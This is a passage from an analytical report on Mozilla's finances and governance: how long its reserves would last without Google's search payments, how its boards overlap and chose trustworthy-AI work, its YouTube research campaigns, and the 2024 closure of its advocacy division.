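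That is still a real decline, and the Foundation had told its board that in 2024 it would double its funding for technical projects, from $1.3 million the year before. It did fund some criticism of the industry, giving $110,000 for work on AI business models and AI policy at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

### How long the reserves would last

At the end of 2024, Mozilla had $1.39 billion in financial assets and no debt. It spent $588 million that year. Without Google's $486 million, its income would have been about $194 million, and it would have had to cover the remaining $394 million from its assets. At that rate, the assets would last about three and a half years.

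This estimate is probably too optimistic if Mozilla carried on as before. About $115 million of the remaining income came from investments and donations, and the investment returns would shrink as Mozilla sold its assets. If the whole $115 million disappeared at once, the reserves would last 2.7 years. Even with the other income intact, Mozilla's plan to spend $650 million in 2026 would reduce how long the reserves last to about three years.

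Since the end of 2022, Mozilla has taken more risk with its reserves. It used to hold only bonds and similar assets that it could sell quickly, but now aims for returns above inflation. The new approach worked well in 2023, but a fall in the markets just after Google stopped paying would leave Mozilla with less to spend.

The calculation also assumes that Mozilla would do nothing in response. In practice it would look for another search partner and cut its costs. An extra $100 million a year from either would make the reserves last 4.7 years instead of 3.5. The calculation leaves out how many users Firefox would lose if Mozilla spent less on it, which might matter most in the long run.

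The Foundation would have less time if it had to rely on its own savings. It began 2024 with $59.9 million for its programmes and budgeted to spend $32.6 million. Without the licence fee, it would have had $11.3 million in income, and at that rate of spending its savings would have run out in less than three years.

Mozilla's reserves as a whole could support the Foundation for much longer. In 2024 the Foundation's spending in total was 3% of the $1.39 billion, a return that a cautious investor might hope to earn after inflation. Most of the reserves presumably came from search, but Google cannot take back what it has already paid. Mozilla could therefore keep paying for research, grants and campaigns on AI after losing Google's money, as long as it did not spend the reserves on Firefox first.

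The companies' AI work is more exposed to a loss of search money. If Mozilla spent $130 million on AI every year, as it planned to in 2026, it would use up the reserves in about eleven years with no other income or returns. But some of that money pays for AI features in Firefox, which would be of little use if the browser lost its users. If Google's payments ended, Mozilla's leaders would have to decide how much of the reserves to risk on keeping Firefox running and how much to set aside for the Foundation.

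## Who oversees the AI work, and how freely it has criticised Google

Mozilla.org, a charity that became fully operational in June 2026, now has the power to divide up Mozilla's reserves. According to Mozilla, the charity owns the group's companies and trademarks, which the Foundation used to own, and pays the Foundation a yearly grant. The Foundation keeps control by appointing most of Mozilla.org's directors. The new structure is meant to make it easier to move money and people around the group as AI changes the web, according to Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we*.

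The change affects the Foundation's AI work because the Foundation used to earn the licence fee as owner of the trademarks. Presumably Mozilla.org now collects the fee, and the Foundation depends on a grant that another board sets each year. Accounts covering the new arrangement are unlikely to appear before 2028.

### Three boards with overlapping members

Each Mozilla company has its own board, but three boards matter most for the AI work and the Google money. The table lists their members according to Mozilla's leadership pages.

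| Board | What it controls | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Grants, fellowships and other charitable programmes; most seats on Mozilla.org's board | Habboo, Macharia, Nelson, Surman, Turvey, Wong |
| Mozilla.org | Group strategy, investments, ownership of the companies, the Foundation's grant | Cooper, Habboo, Lisbonne, Macharia, Nelson, Silber, Skogen Lund, Turvey, Wong |
| Corporation | Firefox, including its AI features and search contracts | Chambers, Cooper, Palaniappan, Parry-Jones, Skogen Lund, Surman |

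Every Foundation director except Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, also sits on Mozilla.org's board. These five directors hold a majority there, so they can protect the Foundation's grant if the other four board members want to cut it. But they are now responsible for Firefox's finances as well, so they would also have to deal with the consequences of a quarrel with Google.

Mozilla Foundation's *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies* (the Corporation's original name) define the company's main purpose as advancing the Foundation's aims of "promoting choice and innovation on the Internet". They also let the shareholder elect the board every year and remove directors without giving a reason. As the shareholder, the Foundation therefore had the legal power to replace the board over a search contract it disliked, a power Mozilla.org now has.

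Nobody outside the Foundation has similar power over its directors. Its bylaws, which hacktivis.me's *Mozilla Foundation has no members* quotes in part, give it no members and leave all decisions to the board, so volunteers, donors and Firefox users have no vote. Surman is the only executive on the board, so the blog is wrong to describe the Foundation as "just executives". But its complaint about accountability is fair, because supporters who think Mozilla is too gentle with Google cannot vote any directors out.

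The Foundation's board has committees for audit and investment. In January 2023 three directors sat on the audit committee, according to a chart in Mozilla Foundation's *Board Meeting* (2023). Mozilla Foundation's wiki page *Board* now lists one director, Nicole Wong, and the Foundation's chief operating officer, Angela Plohman, for the committee. An audit committee is supposed to check accounts that managers prepare, so this one has become less independent if Plohman is a full member rather than just assisting it.

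### The program board

Mozilla's expansion left the Foundation's directors with less time for its charitable work. They oversaw one subsidiary in 2019 and four by 2022. They had handed the programmes to separate committees for finance, diversity and programme work, but in January 2023 managers told them that this arrangement "isn't working yet". The board merged the three committees into a program board of Foundation directors.

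Mozilla Foundation's *Board Meeting* (2023) describes a proposal, put to the directors in October 2023, to give the program board authority over long-term plans, the annual budget, grants above $50,000 and the executive director's performance. The full board would set the programmes' funding three years at a time. Managers said that for 15 years they had given the programmes part of the revenue from Mozilla's products and used it to attract outside donors. The yearly grant from Mozilla.org looks less secure than a three-year allocation.

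The October 2023 papers also help explain why the licence fee rose in 2024. Managers recommended charging the companies more for the trademarks to pay for a small team coordinating the whole group. The Foundation received $4.1 million more from the fee than the 2024 programme budget included, so much of the increase probably paid for central management rather than AI work.

### How the boards chose the AI work

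Mozilla has posted its board presentations from 2018 to February 2024 on its wiki, so outsiders can follow most of the main decisions. In November 2018, staff proposed focusing the Foundation's programmes on "better machine decision making". They wanted people to know when machines were making decisions for them, and to be able to correct mistakes. Mozilla Foundation's *Board Meeting* (2018) quotes Alan Davidson, then a vice president of the Corporation, in support. At least one senior person at the Corporation therefore backed a focus that was likely to bring the Foundation into conflict with Google.

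By February 2019 the Foundation planned to devote 60% of its programme resources to AI, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-02-25* (2019). Staff found the board "deeply appreciative and supportive" of the plans. Over the following months they narrowed the goal to trustworthy AI. Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Plan and Budget* (2020) reported that every programme had done significant AI work in the first year.

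In 2021 the Foundation chose three themes for this work: transparency, data governance and bias. Its research on YouTube came under transparency.

The Foundation and the Corporation planned Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai together at joint board meetings. In January 2022 they agreed a start-up budget of $25 million, including up to $10 million for investments in startups and up to $5 million for AI projects. Mozilla (2022) told the directors that Ventures and Mozilla.ai would each get another $25 million once the joint board had approved their business plans. These sums add up to the $35 million for Ventures and $30 million for Mozilla.ai that Mozilla announced publicly. The Corporation supplied 85% of the initial funding from its reserves, so search money paid for most of it.

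Mozilla.ai began with only a loose idea of what it would make. Managers consulted nearly 30 AI experts, most of whom urged them to find a practical starting point. By October 2022 they had spent $200,000 of the $5 million on trial projects, and the rest became Mozilla.ai's starting capital.

In February 2024 the program board considered new priorities for the Foundation. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Program Board Meeting* (2024), managers proposed to help civil society groups change the public debate about AI, train more responsible technologists, and pay for open data sets. Transparency was no longer a separate theme, but staff still planned to test whether large platforms were giving researchers the data they are entitled to under the EU's Digital Services Act, and to publish a scorecard. Nothing in the plan suggests that the directors wanted to spare Google from criticism.

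### How separate are the charity and the company?

Mitchell Baker chaired the Foundation while serving as chief executive of the Corporation from 2020 until early 2024, so the other Foundation directors were supposed to oversee a company run by their own chair. Baker was also the only Foundation director named on the Corporation's board in the January 2023 chart.

The Corporation paid Baker $6.1 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, ten times what the Foundation paid Surman. Baker's pay had risen from $2.7 million in 2020 to a peak of $6.9 million in 2022. Mozilla defends its pay levels by saying it competes for staff with technology companies that offer high salaries and shares. That may justify the amount, but Baker still had a conflict of interest, chairing a charity that criticised Google while earning a large income from a company that Google largely funded.

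Surman's pay from the Foundation rose from $344,000 in 2022 to $662,000 in 2023, when the board increased it to reflect a larger job. Part of the rise was back pay, because the board backdated the increase to July 2022. The Foundation compares its executives' pay with salaries at other charities, grant-making foundations and technology companies, which count for 30% of the comparison. It began paying its independent directors in 2022, and they received a total of about $410,000 in 2024.

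Mozilla has since separated the top jobs. Nabiha Syed took over the Foundation's programmes as executive director in April 2024, which left Surman to lead the whole group. Syed had run The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology companies. In 2025 Baker left both boards, and Mozilla appointed separate chairs for the Foundation (Wong), the Corporation (Kerry Cooper) and Mozilla.ai (Raffi Krikorian).

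The same people still move between overseeing Mozilla and managing it. Amy Keating was once the Corporation's chief legal officer, joined the Foundation's board in 2023, and is now the group's chief operating officer. Krikorian also left the Foundation's board to become chief technology officer. Mohamed Nanabhay had earlier moved from the same board to running Mozilla Ventures. At the Corporation, Laura Chambers returned to the board after serving as chief executive and now chairs the committee that deals with pay. Such directors know Mozilla well, but a director who may later want a job there has a reason to avoid challenging management.

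These moves have also made the Foundation's board smaller. It had nine directors after Baker left and now has six, although the recruitment committee proposed ten in 2023.

Wong was a vice president and deputy general counsel at Google before working in the Obama administration. This is weak evidence of sympathy for Google, especially since the Mozilla Foundation's leadership page also lists Wong as an adviser to the AI Now Institute.

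The Corporation also supplies legal services to the Foundation, although the Foundation has employed a senior lawyer of its own. The Foundation elects the Corporation's directors at the Corporation's annual meeting, which in 2024 was due to take place during a joint meeting of both boards. This is convenient, but awkward if the Foundation, as a shareholder, wants to question the directors.

### What the safeguards cover

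California law requires a charity's directors to act in good faith in the charity's interest, and the state's attorney general can sue them if they do not. A charity's employees, paid contractors and their relatives must make up less than half of its board. The Foundation is well within this limit, with one executive among six directors. It also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, which Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* lists beside its bylaws.

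Rules like these work best against private gain. A director whose own company wants a Mozilla contract can declare the interest and leave the room. But the whole organisation benefits from the Google contract, so a director with no personal stake could honestly decide that the charity is better off avoiding a fight with the company that pays for most of its work. That decision would probably meet the legal duty of loyalty. Independent directors therefore protect the Foundation from self-dealing much better than from excessive caution.

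Mozilla's newer coordinating bodies could encourage that caution. The heads of all its organisations now meet monthly in a leadership council, which approves policies and decides on major projects and resources. A separate communications council meets every two weeks to keep each organisation "in the loop" and to resolve "conflicting messaging". Any large group might want this kind of coordination, and Mozilla says its organisations keep "a significant degree of independence". Even so, the Corporation is likely to hear about a planned Foundation campaign against Google before the public does, and has regular chances to object.

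### The campaign against YouTube

Between 2020 and 2022 the Foundation ran two large studies of YouTube, which Google owns. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), more than 37,000 volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting videos they wished they had not watched. In ten months they reported 3,362 videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended to them. The volunteers chose to take part and decided what to report, so the study cannot measure how common bad recommendations are.

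*Does This Button Work?* (2022) had a stronger design because it randomly assigned participants to groups, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from the kind of people who volunteered. About 22,700 people used a version of the extension that added a button for rejecting a video. The button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each group, such as "dislike" or "not interested", and none in the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos. The most effective option, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "not interested" prevented only 11%.

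The Foundation used the research to argue for laws that would open platforms to outside scrutiny. In the United States, it had won the support of only three policymakers by October 2022, against a target of 25. It did better in Europe, where a European Commission report on giving researchers access to platform data cited Mozilla nine times. Managers told the program board that this was the culmination of more than three years of "sustained pressure campaigns aimed at Google".

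This is the best evidence against the claim that Google has captured Mozilla. The Foundation spent years embarrassing Google, its main source of income, and its managers presented the campaign to directors as an achievement. Google's payments to Mozilla hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. If Google objected in private, the campaign continued anyway.

The Corporation has also opposed Google. In July 2023 it publicly rejected Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites check whether a visitor's browser and device were genuine. Critics feared that sites would use it to shut out less common browsers. Google dropped the plan that November. But Firefox was one of the browsers at risk, so the Corporation was defending its own business. The YouTube studies are better evidence of independence because Firefox had little to gain from them.

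Mozilla's criticisms of YouTube threatened little of its income, which comes from search. Criticism of the AI answers in Google's search results would be a harder test of Mozilla's independence, since it earns royalties from advertisements on the same pages. Mozilla's general warnings about the concentration of AI in a few companies, which it repeated in its 2026 annual report, do not put those royalties at risk in the same way.

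### The end of the advocacy division

In November 2024 the Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division, according to TechCrunch. The Foundation said it was reorganising to become more agile and have more impact, and that advocacy would continue within its other teams.

The closure of the division responsible for the campaigns was a sharp change of direction. In January 2023 managers had told the board that advocacy and philanthropy were "now core Mozilla capacities". In February 2024, nine months before the closure, they told the program board that Mozilla's leadership on generative AI and consumer technology was "sorely needed".

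The timing could raise suspicions of Google's influence. The ruling against Google three months earlier had put Mozilla's income at risk, and Mozilla was preparing to defend the payments. It might have found a team that specialised in attacking Google inconvenient.

The layoffs may have had more ordinary causes. The board had hired Syed, the new executive director, partly to rethink the Foundation's strategy, and the full board was due to review the programmes with her that September, two months before the layoffs. Fundraising had fallen short, and the advocacy team spent almost all its budget on salaries, so closing it was a quick way to save money. The court ruling could also have contributed by making managers worry about future income, even if they had no wish to please Google.

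The financial explanation has a weakness, because closing the team put some donations at risk. Managers had told the program board that more advocacy led directly to more money from small donors. A new leader's change of strategy, together with pressure to cut costs, still seems a more likely reason for the closure than an attempt to protect the Google contract. Board papers could provide better evidence than the timing does, but the presentations on Mozilla's wiki stop in February 2024.

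The layoffs also make the Foundation's later conduct harder to interpret. If it has campaigned less against Google since 2024, the simplest explanation is that it dismissed many of the people who ran such campaigns. It would be fairer to compare its treatment of Google with its treatment of companies that do not pay Mozilla. Before the cuts, the same division investigated how carmakers collect data about drivers, and a US senator used its findings to question 14 carmakers. If the Foundation still investigated other companies in this way but avoided Google, that would be much better evidence of Google's influence than a general decline in campaigning.

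The closure has probably given the Corporation more say over what Mozilla tells governments about AI. In early 2024 the Foundation and the Corporation each had a team working on AI policy. The Foundation's current leadership page lists vice presidents for fundraising, finance, community and strategic growth, but nobody in charge of advocacy or policy. Linda Griffin, an executive at the Corporation, is responsible for public policy across all of Mozilla's organisations, including policy on AI.
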